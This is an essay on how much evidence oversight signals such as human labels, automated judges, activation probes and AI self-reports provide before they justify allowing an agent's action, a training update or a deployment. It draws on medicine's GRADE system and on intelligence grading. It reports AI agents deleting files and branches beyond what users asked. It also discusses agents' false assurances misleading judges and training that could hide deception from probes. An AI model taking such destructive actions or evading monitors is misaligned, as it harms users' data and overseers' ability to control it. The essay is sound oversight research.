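# Tiered evidence standards for what oversight signals may license an AI to do

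## What an oversight signal is and when it is strong enough to act on

An AI agent is a language model that does a task by issuing computer commands, such as those to read files, run programs and send requests to other services. Most of these commands are harmless, but a few can do lasting damage, so a person or software has to decide which to allow, usually before anyone can see the results.

Suppose an agent tidying up a software project proposes to delete a folder of old files. Earlier in the session, the user remarked that the project was full of junk. A second model, which checks every command, scores this one as acceptable. A small classifier attached to the agent's internal workings gives a normal reading. The agent has written that nothing depends on the files. All of this is relevant to whether the deletion should be allowed, but none of it is conclusive.

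Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the AI developer's own incident log. A user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. A more explicit instruction is not always better evidence. In a test from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when to hold back, the instruction was to archive a single file and then permanently delete everything in the documents folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash carried it out without asking, and deleted the archive it had just made.

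### Signals and what they license

An oversight signal is any input from which an AI system or its overseers can learn whether its conduct is acceptable. A human label is a person's judgment of an AI output or proposed action, such as a user's remark or an outright approval. An automated judge is a model that scores or approves what another model does. A probe is a classifier that developers train on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output, to detect one property such as deception. Probes are one kind of interpretability readout, which measures a model's internals instead of its output. A self-report is a model's own statement, such as an assurance, about its actions, reasoning, confidence or goals.

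These signals can influence one another. If the agent's assurance convinces the judge, the judge's approval partly repeats the self-report. For this reason, Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its judge sees. A second signal corroborates the first only to the extent that their errors have different causes.

A signal licenses an action when it is sufficient grounds for allowing it. At the smallest scale, it can license a single action, like the deletion. It can also license a training update, in which developers adjust the model to produce more of what the signal rewards. The largest step is deployment or wider autonomy, such as releasing a model to the public or letting it work overnight with nobody approving its commands. An error has wider effects at each step. Wrongly approving one deletion destroys one folder. In training, scattered wrong labels tend to cancel out, but a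 consistent mistake becomes part of how the model behaves. After a deployment, every user is exposed to any problems the evidence did not reveal.

### How much a signal should change one's mind

A check on dangerous actions can fail in two ways, and each has its own rate:

miss rate = dangerous actions let through / all dangerous actions

false-alarm rate = harmless actions blocked / all harmless actions

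Neither the miss rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, because a judge can get a miss rate of zero by blocking everything and a false-alarm rate of zero by allowing everything. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as judges on 3,010 samples of good and bad conduct. For most of them, a lower miss rate came with a higher false-alarm rate.

Half the samples in that benchmark are misbehaviour, because its designers paired each bad example with a good one. Misbehaviour is much rarer in ordinary work. The base rate, which is how common dangerous actions are before anyone consults a signal, has a large effect on what a signal means. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that an agent proposes 1,000 deletions, of which 100 are dangerous, and that the judge has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

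| | Judge passes | Judge raises an alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deletions | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Dangerous deletions | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Before the judge reviews it, a deletion has a 90% chance of being safe. Of the 830 deletions the judge passes, 810 (97.6%) are safe. Of the 170 it flags, slightly more than half are also safe. If only 10 of the 1,000 deletions were dangerous, about 7% of those the judge flagged would be dangerous, even with the same error rates.

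Bayes' rule gives the same result without the table. It is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that the deletion is safe. The judge passes 90% of safe deletions and 20% of dangerous ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. Multiplying the starting odds of 9 to 1 by 4.5 gives 40.5 to 1, which is the same 97.6% as before.

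The strength of a signal as evidence of harm depends only on the likelihood ratio, which is its frequency in harmful cases divided by its frequency in benign ones. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, gives the example of evidence that appears in just 1 in 100 harmful cases. If it appears in only 1 in 1,000 benign cases, the likelihood ratio is 10 and the evidence is fairly strong. Evidence that appears in a fifth of harmful cases and four fifths of benign ones is evidence that a case is benign. A probe that rarely fires may therefore still be worth heeding when it does, though little could be inferred when it doesn't.

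### The threshold for acting

Is 97.6% enough? That depends on what happens if the deletion turns out to be one of the 20. Let p be the probability that the action is safe, B the benefit of allowing a safe action and C the net harm of allowing a dangerous one, both measured against blocking it. Allowing the action is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, and blocking it is worth zero. So allowing is better when pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

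p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the threshold. When harm and benefit are equal it is one half, and it approaches certainty as the harm grows.

Suppose deleting the folder saves someone a minute. If the project has a backup, restoring files deleted by mistake takes 19 minutes, so the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. The base rate alone (90%) is below that, but a pass from the judge is enough to clear it. If there is no backup, redoing the lost work would take 999 minutes, a little over two working days. The threshold is then 99.9%, and the same pass does not license the deletion.

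Raising the odds from 9 to 1 to the required 999 to 1 takes a likelihood ratio of 111. A judge with the same false-alarm rate would need a miss rate of about 0.8% instead of 20%. Another option is to add a probe whose normal reading has a likelihood ratio of 25. If the judge and the probe err independently, their combined ratio is 4.5 × 25, or just over 111. In practice, the easiest option is often to make a backup, which lowers C without changing the evidence.

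On November 4, 2026, Claude was asked to renumber pages and instead deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the files were recovered only because Dropbox, where Baude kept them, stored earlier versions out of the agent's reach. Whether a deletion is reversible therefore depends on the system around it as much as on the command, and overseers can misjudge that system. Cross also describes an incident that September in which Claude Code was told to change only a test copy of a project. A link between Windows folders led it out of the copy, and it deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds. Anyone who had approved that action as low-stakes would have had the wrong C in mind and little time to notice.

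*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes approval gates that sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. The gates then apply fixed rules to refuse some actions and approve others, and a person decides the rest.

### Where the threshold comes from

The legal scholar John Kaplan set out this reasoning for trials in "Decision Theory and the Fact-Finding Process", a 1968 article in the *Stanford Law Review*. Under his formula, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 / (1 + Dg/Di). Dg measures how bad it would be to let a guilty defendant go free, and Di how bad it would be to punish an innocent one. This is the threshold above, with Dg as B and Di as C. Ligertwood calculates in *The Uncertainty of Proof* that the jury needs a probability above 10/11 if a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful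 acquittal, and above 1/2 if they are equally bad.

Ligertwood also objects to the formula. If a man suspected of a string of burglaries had a bad record, no job and no family to support, a jury might think that acquitting him if he were guilty would do great harm and convicting him if he were innocent would do rather little. The formula would then let the jury convict on a slight probability. Criminal courts do not permit this; they apply the same standard whatever the consequences. The objection seems serious where the question is whether someone deserves punishment, but it has less force against decisions about what to allow next, which make up most AI oversight. Kaplow includes the licensing of drivers, drugs and nuclear power plants among such decisions and argues that the rule for them should take account of consequences. For example, a regulator may rightly refuse to license a nuclear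 plant because of a small probability of disaster.

Medical decision theory has the same formula, though doctors have not widely adopted it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits it to Pauker and Kassirer, who set the probability of disease at which to start treatment by weighing the net benefit of treating the sick against the net harm of treating the healthy. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) also allows for further testing, using two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the upper one, and orders another test in between. For the agent with the old folder, the counterpart of another test is asking the user, which is worth doing when the answer could change the decision and the interruption would do less harm than the mistakes it would prevent.

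This calculation requires numbers for B and C, which are often unrealistic to expect. It is hard to say, for example, how many minutes a year of lecture notes is worth. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) instead start from the probability and work out how much worse one error would have to be than the other to change the decision. At odds of 40.5 to 1, allowing the deletion is right as long as a mistaken deletion would be less than about 40 times as bad as a needless refusal. People who could not put a value on the folder may still be able to judge whether that is true.

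A low average loss can also hide a small chance of a very large one. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore sets two limits on when an agent may act on what it has stored from earlier sessions. The agent abstains if either the expected loss or the probability of a loss above a set size is too high.

### Reliability, confidence and stakes

People may call a signal "not good enough" for different reasons. The signal may be unreliable, with a high miss rate or false-alarm rate. Its reliability may be uncertain, because nobody has tested it enough or in the right conditions. Or the signal may be reliable and well tested, but the action may be too dangerous to allow on the basis of that signal. The remedies are, respectively, a better signal, more testing, and a less dangerous action.

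Anthropic measured the miss rate of an early version of its judge much less precisely than its false-alarm rate. The judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands from the company's staff, and it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions drawn from real sessions. That is about nine misses, which gives a standard 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The likelihood ratio of a pass could therefore be anywhere from about 3 to 11. The false-alarm rate is uncertain by only a fraction of a percentage point because it rests on 10,000 commands. Somebody had refused or flagged each of the 52 dangerous actions, so the count leaves out any that nobody noticed.

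More data would not fix this if it were the wrong kind. For example, a later version of the judge missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) warns against reading that as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were built to find the judge's weak points.

When a rate is uncertain, one option is to base the decision on the unfavourable end of its plausible range. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to AI agents, sets its rule in advance and approves a gate only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of harm is at most 0.25 and the 95% lower bound on task success is at least 0.37. A promising estimate from a handful of runs would fail because its bounds would be too wide. This caution matters more for a deployment than for a single command, because thousands of later decisions would rest on the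 same judge. If that judge's true miss rate is 30% rather than 17%, the extra misses do not average out over those decisions.

The stakes affect B and C but do not change the evidence. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes evidence as lying on a continuum and decisions as categorical, with the threshold linking the two. A grade, meaning a rating of how far people can rely on a signal or a body of evidence, would have to cover both reliability and the confidence behind it. What the grade permits would also depend on the stakes.

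Medicine, intelligence work and the law have graded evidence for decades. The question is whether overseers can also grade human labels, automated judges, interpretability readouts and self-reports, and set what each grade permits, from a single command to a training update or a deployment.

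## GRADE: how medicine rates evidence and ties it to recommendations

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is medicine's standard scheme for rating evidence. An informal group of researchers began work on it in 2000 because the many grading systems then in use were causing confusion. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use it.

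In GRADE, reviewers first rate how certain the evidence is, and a guideline panel then decides what to recommend and how strongly. The reviewers consider only the evidence, while the panel also considers what happens to patients if its recommendation is wrong.

### Rating the certainty

In GRADE, certainty is how sure reviewers are that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. They rate it as high, moderate, low or very low. Each outcome gets its own rating, because the same trials may give good evidence about deaths but poor evidence about quality of life.

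The starting level depends on study design. Randomised trials start at high, because assigning patients by chance tends to balance the groups even on factors nobody has measured. Observational studies of a treatment start at low, because people who receive a treatment often differ from those who don't, and statistical adjustment may not remove the difference. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating and three to raise it.

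| Reason | What reviewers look for | Rating moves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as assessors who knew which patients had the treatment | Down |
| Inconsistency | Studies that disagree for no known reason | Down |
| Imprecision | Too little data to tell which side of the threshold the effect is on | Down |
| Indirectness | Patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question | Down |
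| Publication bias | Signs that studies with unwelcome results are missing | Down |
| Large effect | An effect too big for hidden differences between groups to explain easily | Up |
| Dose-response gradient | A larger dose that goes with a larger effect | Up |
| Opposing confounding | Hidden differences that would have shrunk the observed effect | Up |

A serious concern usually costs one level and a very serious one costs two.

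*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of whether corticosteroids shorten the hospital stay of people admitted with pneumonia. The review found nine randomised trials, so the rating starts at high. In the three trials with a low risk of bias, which had 1,288 patients, the drugs shortened the stay by 1.00 day. In the other six, which had only 359 patients, they shortened it by 4.41 days. Because the three better trials provided most of the evidence and their results were clearly different, the reviewers relied on them alone and did not lower the rating for bias.

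The 95% confidence interval for those three trials runs from 0.21 to 1.79 days. It excludes zero, so imprecision is no reason to doubt that the drugs shorten the stay. If the remaining three domains raise no concerns, the final rating for that claim is high. But suppose a reduction matters to patients only if it is at least half a day. The interval includes smaller reductions, so reviewers would rate the same evidence as moderate, because of imprecision, for the claim that the drugs shorten the stay enough to matter.

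A flaw does not always lower the rating, because the direction of the bias matters. In trials of the malaria drug primaquine, doctors knew which patients were taking it and so were more likely to blame it for any symptoms. The trials still found no increase in side effects. The reviewers had no reason to trust this result less, because the bias would have exaggerated the harm. Likewise, a safety test known to be harder than real use could support a claim that the miss rate in real use is no higher than the rate measured in the test.

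Publication bias is harder to deal with because reviewers must judge evidence they cannot see. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, 22 were not published and 11 were published as positive. Journal readers would therefore have seen 51 trials, 48 of them apparently positive, when the agency considered only about half of all the trials positive. An AI developer that published only the tests its model passed would mislead readers in the same way.

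A large effect can raise observational evidence above low. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can raise it by one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can raise it by two. The odds of sudden infant death are about 4.5 times higher for babies who sleep on their fronts than for those who sleep on their backs, so this evidence can move from low to moderate. A dose-response gradient can also raise the rating, but it needs more care because a confounder can produce one. Several studies found that pancreatic cancer risk rose with coffee consumption, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

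Evidence that a treatment causes harm can be strong without a comparison group. In a database of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 0.85 per 1,000 went to hospital with a perforated bowel within 30 days. Guyatt and colleagues treat this as high-certainty evidence because hardly anyone perforates a bowel spontaneously in a given month. A log of files that an agent wrongly deleted would be good evidence for the same reason, as long as it was complete and not limited to the deletions somebody noticed.

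The rating also depends on how people intend to use the answer. Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt (2024), in *Assessing the certainty of the evidence in systematic reviews*, work through six observational studies in which people who ate breakfast cereal had a 15% lower risk of death. If the question is whether eating cereal prevents deaths, the evidence starts at low, and disagreement among the studies lowers it to very low. If the question is only whether cereal eaters live longer, observational studies are the right design, so the evidence starts at high and ends at moderate. An oversight signal can likewise be used to predict or to intervene. A probe may predict deception well enough to flag a session for review and still be a poor target for training, since a change that stops the probe from detecting deception may not remove the deception.

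### From certainty to a recommendation

A GRADE recommendation is for or against an option and is either strong or conditional (also called weak). According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, a strong recommendation suggests that all or almost all people would choose the option, while a conditional one suggests that informed people are likely to make different choices.

High or moderate certainty evidence usually supports a strong recommendation, and low or very low certainty evidence usually supports a conditional one, according to the summary points in HIFA's *BMJ: Final papers on GRADE* (2025). But a strong recommendation also requires the benefits to clearly outweigh the harms, given what patients value. Panels making recommendations for a whole population may also consider cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity.

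Certainty about a treatment's effects is not enough to justify a strong recommendation. Suppose excellent trials show that a blood thinner prevents ten strokes per 1,000 patients and causes ten serious bleeds. Someone who dreads a stroke might take it, and someone who has already had a bad bleed might not, so a strong recommendation would be wrong for many patients even though the panel knows exactly what the drug does. In the threshold formula, better evidence makes the probabilities more certain but does not settle how much B and C are worth. A grade therefore cannot determine a permission by itself, and GRADE deliberately ties recommendations only loosely to grades.

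It is loose in the other direction too. GRADE discourages strong recommendations on weak evidence but recognises five exceptions, which MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* describes as cases in which a panel would have little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. They are:

- **A life-threatening situation.** Weak evidence suggests that a treatment may save lives. For example, a panel may strongly recommend vitamin K for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who has a bleed in the brain.
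- **Uncertain benefit and certain harm.** A panel may strongly oppose whole-body scans to screen healthy people for cancer, because the benefit is doubtful and the harms are well established.
- **Options that may be equally good, one of them clearly safer.** For an early stomach lymphoma, clearing a bacterial infection may work as well as more drastic treatment, and it certainly does less damage.
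- **Options that are equally good, one of them possibly more dangerous.** Several drugs control blood pressure well, but weak evidence of harm to the fetus is enough to rule some of them out in pregnancy.
- **Possible catastrophe.** Testosterone has modest, well-established benefits, but a panel may strongly oppose it for men with prostate cancer because it might make the cancer grow.

The panel uses weak evidence to justify doing something risky only in the life-threatening case. In the other four, it uses weak evidence to avoid harm or choose the safer option. This asymmetry seems right for AI oversight too. A doubtful probe reading may be good enough to pause an agent but not to let it delete a database, and the exception for emergencies would rarely apply, because an agent can usually wait.

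In practice, panels have often made strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence outside the exceptions GRADE allows. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (Alexander et al., 2014) examined all 116 guidelines that the World Health Organization (WHO) issued from 2007 to 2012. In 43 of them, panels had used GRADE and rated both certainty and strength. These 43 guidelines contained 289 strong recommendations, of which 160 (55%) rested on evidence of low certainty (95) or very low certainty (65). A follow-up, *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, found that such recommendations were often inconsistent with GRADE's guidance.

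Some of these recommendations may have been sensible. Still, the first study notes that panel members are sometimes reluctant to make weak recommendations, and a rule that "usually" applies makes it easy for them to issue strong ones instead. An AI developer with a release date would presumably be similarly reluctant to say "not yet", so a scheme that allows exceptions should at least require anyone who invokes one to say which exception it is.

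### Diagnostic tests

GRADE's treatment of diagnostic tests is the part closest to AI oversight. Like a judge or a probe, a test sorts cases into those that need action and those that don't. *GRADE Guidelines 30* (Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues) lists tests among the many kinds of evidence reviewers have applied GRADE to.

Medicine usually reports a test's accuracy as sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects (one minus the miss rate), and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears (one minus the false-alarm rate). Under GRADE, an accuracy study can start at high without being a randomised trial if it takes patients whose diagnosis is in doubt and compares the test with the best available way of establishing the truth. A study that compares obviously ill patients with healthy volunteers tends to make the test look better than it is, which is a reason to rate its evidence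 down.

But we can be highly certain of a test's accuracy and still be uncertain whether the test helps anyone. Suppose a test has the same error rates as the judge in the deletion example, so that among 1,000 people, 100 of them ill, it detects 80 of the ill and wrongly flags 90 of the healthy. If the disease has an effective treatment, the 80 may benefit a great deal. If it has none, the test is just as accurate, but the 80 gain little except the knowledge that they are ill, while the 90 go through needless worry and perhaps a risky follow-up procedure.

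For this reason, GRADE treats a test's accuracy as indirect evidence of benefit. The most direct evidence comes from a trial that randomly assigns people to be tested or not and then follows their health. Without such a trial, a panel has to infer benefit from three claims: the test is accurate, doctors act on the result, and what they do improves the patient's health. The panel should consider the certainty of each claim, because weak evidence for one undermines the conclusion even if the others are well supported.

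The same chain applies to the judge that checks an agent's deletions. Its miss rate and false-alarm rate measure only the first link. An alarm must also trigger a response, such as a block or a question that the user reads before answering. A block must then prevent the loss, which it won't if the agent deletes the same files with a different command. To test the whole chain, a developer could randomly assign sessions to run with or without the judge, in copies of real projects where mistakes do no damage, and count the lost files.

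The weaknesses in the miss rates that Anthropic measured for its judge also fall under separate GRADE domains. There were only 52 dangerous actions (imprecision), and somebody had noticed all of them (risk of bias). The later synthetic attacks were unlike ordinary work (indirectness).

Brozek and colleagues extend GRADE to mathematical models, such as those that predict how an epidemic will spread. They argue that the certainty of a model's output depends on both the model and the data that go into it. The same seems true of automated judges, since even an excellent one can be wrong if its only evidence is an agent's false assurance.

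### Tests of GRADE itself

Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, found that raters agreed more when they used GRADE than when they relied on an overall impression. They asked 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group to assess the evidence for 16 outcomes. After two training exercises, each rater recorded an overall impression and then rated the same evidence with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a pair of raters rose from 0.31 with overall impressions to 0.66 with GRADE among the students, and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members.

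Before using GRADE, the experts agreed with one another no better than the students did. Everyone used GRADE second, so part of the improvement may have come from looking at the evidence again. Adding raters raised reliability further, to 0.84 for four students, but having pairs discuss their ratings and agree on one did not.

Raters can agree and still be wrong, so it also matters whether their ratings predict anything. In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) started with 50 bodies of evidence that reviewers had graded as high. The researchers reconstructed earlier states of each, when fewer trials were available, as 160 documents. Thirteen professional reviewers who did not know the final results graded these documents, using the version of GRADE that US government-funded review centres use. If the grades were informative,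 the results in highly graded documents should have changed less as more trials came in.

The grades were only slightly informative about which results would remain stable. Experts in an earlier survey had expected at least 86% of high-grade results to remain stable, but Gartlehner and colleagues found that 71% to 76% did, depending on the definition of stability. The experts had expected at most 33% of the lowest-grade results to remain stable, but 54% did under the strictest definition. The researchers also calculated how often a stable result had a better grade than an unstable one, counting ties as half. This index was between 0.56 and 0.58, on a scale where grades assigned at random would score 0.5 and perfect grades would score 1.

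The design probably makes the low grades look too harsh. Every document came from a body of evidence that eventually earned a high grade, so the sample left out treatments whose evidence never became convincing. The researchers also compared the early trials with a final result that included those same trials. And a result can remain stable because every new trial repeats the same mistake.

In a later study, *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues (2024) avoided the first of these problems by comparing 150 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of health research, with their updated versions. They checked whether each review's main result kept both its direction and its statistical significance.

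| Certainty in the original review | Reviews | Result kept direction and significance |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High-certainty evidence was clearly more stable than the rest, but very low-certainty evidence was about as stable as moderate-certainty evidence. This test was looser than Gartlehner's, which also considered changes in the size of the effect, and this may partly explain why the high grade did better. The number of limitations in the evidence was more informative than the lower grades. Results held up in 93% of cases with no limitations, 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three.

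Neither study supports treating GRADE's four levels as four distinct degrees of reliability. The top level does seem to indicate higher reliability, but the evidence for the distinctions below it is weak. Anyone designing grades for AI signals should be wary of giving each level a different permission before checking that the levels predict different error rates. They could check this much faster than medicine can, because a judge makes thousands of decisions a day and a drug trial takes years.

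### Objections and the 2025 revision

Over two decades, guidance on GRADE spread across many papers, some of which went out of date. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shorter version, explained in seven articles in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that covers the essentials for comparing two treatments. Core GRADE keeps the four levels and the five reasons to rate down. It rates each study as having either low or high risk of bias, and it drops opposing confounding as a reason to rate up, leaving two. These changes are hard to reconcile with the GRADE Working Group's own requirements, which include considering all eight reasons to rate down or up and discourage modified versions.

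The simplified scheme still requires judgment. For instance, reviewers have to decide how many flaws put a study at high risk of bias. *Core GRADE 4* cites one review that required a single flaw, another that required two out of seven and a third that required three out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two flaws reasonable, but say the question may be impossible to resolve because nobody knows how often a risk of bias produces bias. They ask reviewers to state and explain their choice.

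In a letter responding to Guyatt and colleagues' introduction, one critic objects that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed clinical studies. Lukman Thalib, a researcher updating a systematic review, raised a related problem with Gordon Guyatt, a leading developer of GRADE. Thalib had only one small trial, with a handful of events in one group and one in the other. Reviewers cannot find inconsistency in a single study, and Thalib thought they could not find publication bias either, so the rating came out misleadingly high.

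Guyatt replies on Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page that Thalib misapplied the scheme. He says the trial was far too small, which justifies lowering the rating by two levels for imprecision, possibly three, and that reviewers can suspect publication bias even with one study. He adds that ratings should reflect the "educated, thoughtful gestalts" of the people who make them. If a rating seems too high, they should look again at the reasons for lowering it.

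Guyatt gives similar advice about two large trials with 2,950 participants in total, whose results ranged from a 25% reduction in deaths to a 13% increase. If this range were the only problem, Guyatt would be inclined to lower the rating by two levels. If reviewers had already lowered it for another reason, one more level might be enough, because "very low" could seem too harsh for the evidence as a whole.

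This is a reasonable way to stop a formula from producing silly answers, but if reviewers may adjust the steps until the result matches their judgment, the steps explain that judgment more than they constrain it. The explanation is still useful because readers who disagree can see exactly where they do. It is less useful when the grader wants a particular answer, as a developer might when grading the evidence for its own model's safety.

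Careful grading is also slow. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) timed reviewers rating networks of trials that compare several treatments. With GRADE, the median time per network ranged from 160 to 481 minutes. A guideline panel can spend that long because one recommendation covers many patients. Overseers could do the same for a deployment decision, or to grade a judge before they rely on it, but not for each command.

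Automation may reduce the effort GRADE requires. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, a tool the working group is developing to apply explicit decision rules under human oversight. The group is still evaluating the first version and plans to add generative AI later. In a separate project, Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) compared automated, rule-based ratings with the consensus of human reviewers on 374 treatment comparisons. The ratings matched in all 292 comparisons with a single study and in 96% of the rest, which is much better agreement than Mustafa's raters achieved. This shows that software can apply the rules as reviewers do, but it doesn't show that the resulting grades predict which findings will last.

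## The Admiralty Code and police intelligence grading

GRADE suits questions that reviewers can study for hours using trials with published methods. Intelligence officers often have to grade a single unverified claim from someone who may be mistaken or lying. Many use the Admiralty Code, which the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted. The code grades each report with a letter for its source and a number for its information.

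| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

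These labels come from a US Army manual. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) tested the manual's scales on army officers. The letter rests mainly on the source's record, and the manual treats it as an estimate of how often that source's reports turn out to be true. The number rates how probable a single report's content is, given everything else the analysts know. A B2 report therefore comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true.

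A NATO standard from 2003 describes the grades more fully. An A source is "tried and trusted", while an E source "has proved unworthy of any confidence". A report gets a 1 if it agrees with information analysts already have from a different source. It gets a 5 if it contradicts earlier reports or describes a sharp departure from the target's usual behaviour.

### Why the source and the information get separate grades

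Suppose an informant who has been right for years reports that a warship will sail tonight, but the ship is in dry dock with its engines out. That report is graded A5. The informant may have misheard or been fed a false story, so it makes sense to ask how they know. Now suppose a stranger telephones to say that another ship has sailed, and a patrol aircraft and a coastal radar station have both already seen it at sea. That report is graded F1, and the stranger's lack of a record hardly matters. Averaging the letter and the number into a single grade would put both reports near the middle and hide the difference between them.

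The odds formula shows why a good source can still be wrong about an unlikely event. Suppose the informant reports a departure on 90% of the nights when a ship sails and 10% of the nights when it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 9. If the odds of sailing were even beforehand, the report raises them to 9 to 1. If the ship was in dry dock and the odds were 1 to 99, the same report raises them only to 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%.

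However, the share of a source's past reports that were true is not a likelihood ratio. An informant who reports every night that no ship will sail may be right 95% of the time and still be useless. An automated judge's grade as a source would therefore have to be based on its miss rate and false-alarm rate rather than its overall accuracy.

The Code also grades sources that "cannot be judged" (F) separately from bad ones (E). Analysts should discount an E source because its record is poor. An F source has no record, so they should test it before relying on it or holding anything against it. A new model's self-reports start at F, and so does an established judge when agents begin a kind of work it hasn't been tested on. GRADE has no equivalent level, so a body of evidence can be rated "very low" either because it is badly flawed or because there is hardly any of it.

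### How people use the scales

Under the Code, raters are supposed to judge the source and the information independently, but they seldom do. Samet describes a 1968 study in which Baker, McKendry and Mace examined the grades officers gave reports during a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of the graded reports, 87% had a matching letter and number (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% had the grade B2. Grades do little to separate good reports from bad ones when about three quarters of them are the same.

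Matching grades can be correct, since good sources tend to give true reports. When analysts know nothing else, the source's record is their best guide to whether a report is true. But a rater who gives a B source's report a 2 on that basis alone has used the same evidence twice, and a reader may take the 2 as separate support. The right grade in that case seems to be B6.

In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course graded reports for which the school had a model answer. Their grades differed from the model answer about one time in seven for the source and about half the time for the information. A flow chart of simple questions did not help.

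Samet then tested 37 army captains who were finishing an intelligence course, in two sessions two weeks apart. In one task, they saw one half of a grade and estimated the probability of each value of the other half. Ten captains gave every value the same probability, as if the two scales were independent. The other 27 expected the halves to match. They also treated "cannot be judged" as unfavorable. For a report from an F source, they put the probability of a 5 at 21% and of a 1 at 9%.

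In another task, the captains chose between pairs of reports in which one had the better letter and the other the better number. They chose the one with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. They also estimated how likely a reported event was under each combination of grades. Their estimates averaged 81% for B2, 75% for E1 and 38% for A5, so they rated an event about twice as likely when the report was confirmed but its source unreliable as when the report was improbable but its source completely reliable.

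The captains ranked the combinations in much the same order, but their individual estimates varied widely around the averages, from 40% to 80% for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true". If the threshold for acting is 60%, two officers who agree about the stakes could read the same grade and make opposite decisions.

Fifty years later, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Participants saw only a code, such as A5 or C1, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. The researchers asked every question except the one about trustworthiness twice, to check whether each person answered consistently.

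These participants mostly gave the two halves of the code equal weight. The analysts rated E1 as slightly more accurate than A5, while the public showed no difference. Samet had asked about concrete events, such as an attack on a camp, which may be why his captains gave more weight to the number. When asked how trustworthy the information was, both groups gave more weight to the source. The analysts otherwise answered much like the public, so professional experience seems to have made little difference.

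An earlier study by several of the same researchers had found that analysts' answers were most stable when the two halves of a code agreed (A1 or E5) and least stable when they conflicted (A5 or E1). Kelly and colleagues suspected that this was because the scoring rule favoured answers near the ends of the scale, where A1 and E5 tend to fall. Under a new rule, answers were most stable for codes in between, such as A3. But the new rule mildly penalises extreme answers, so it may be biased against them.

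A fairer test compares C3 with A5 and E1, because all three receive mid-range ratings. In the earlier study's data, the average error was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, and only the gap between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Clashing grades may well be harder to interpret, but the evidence for this is weak.

### Proposed repairs

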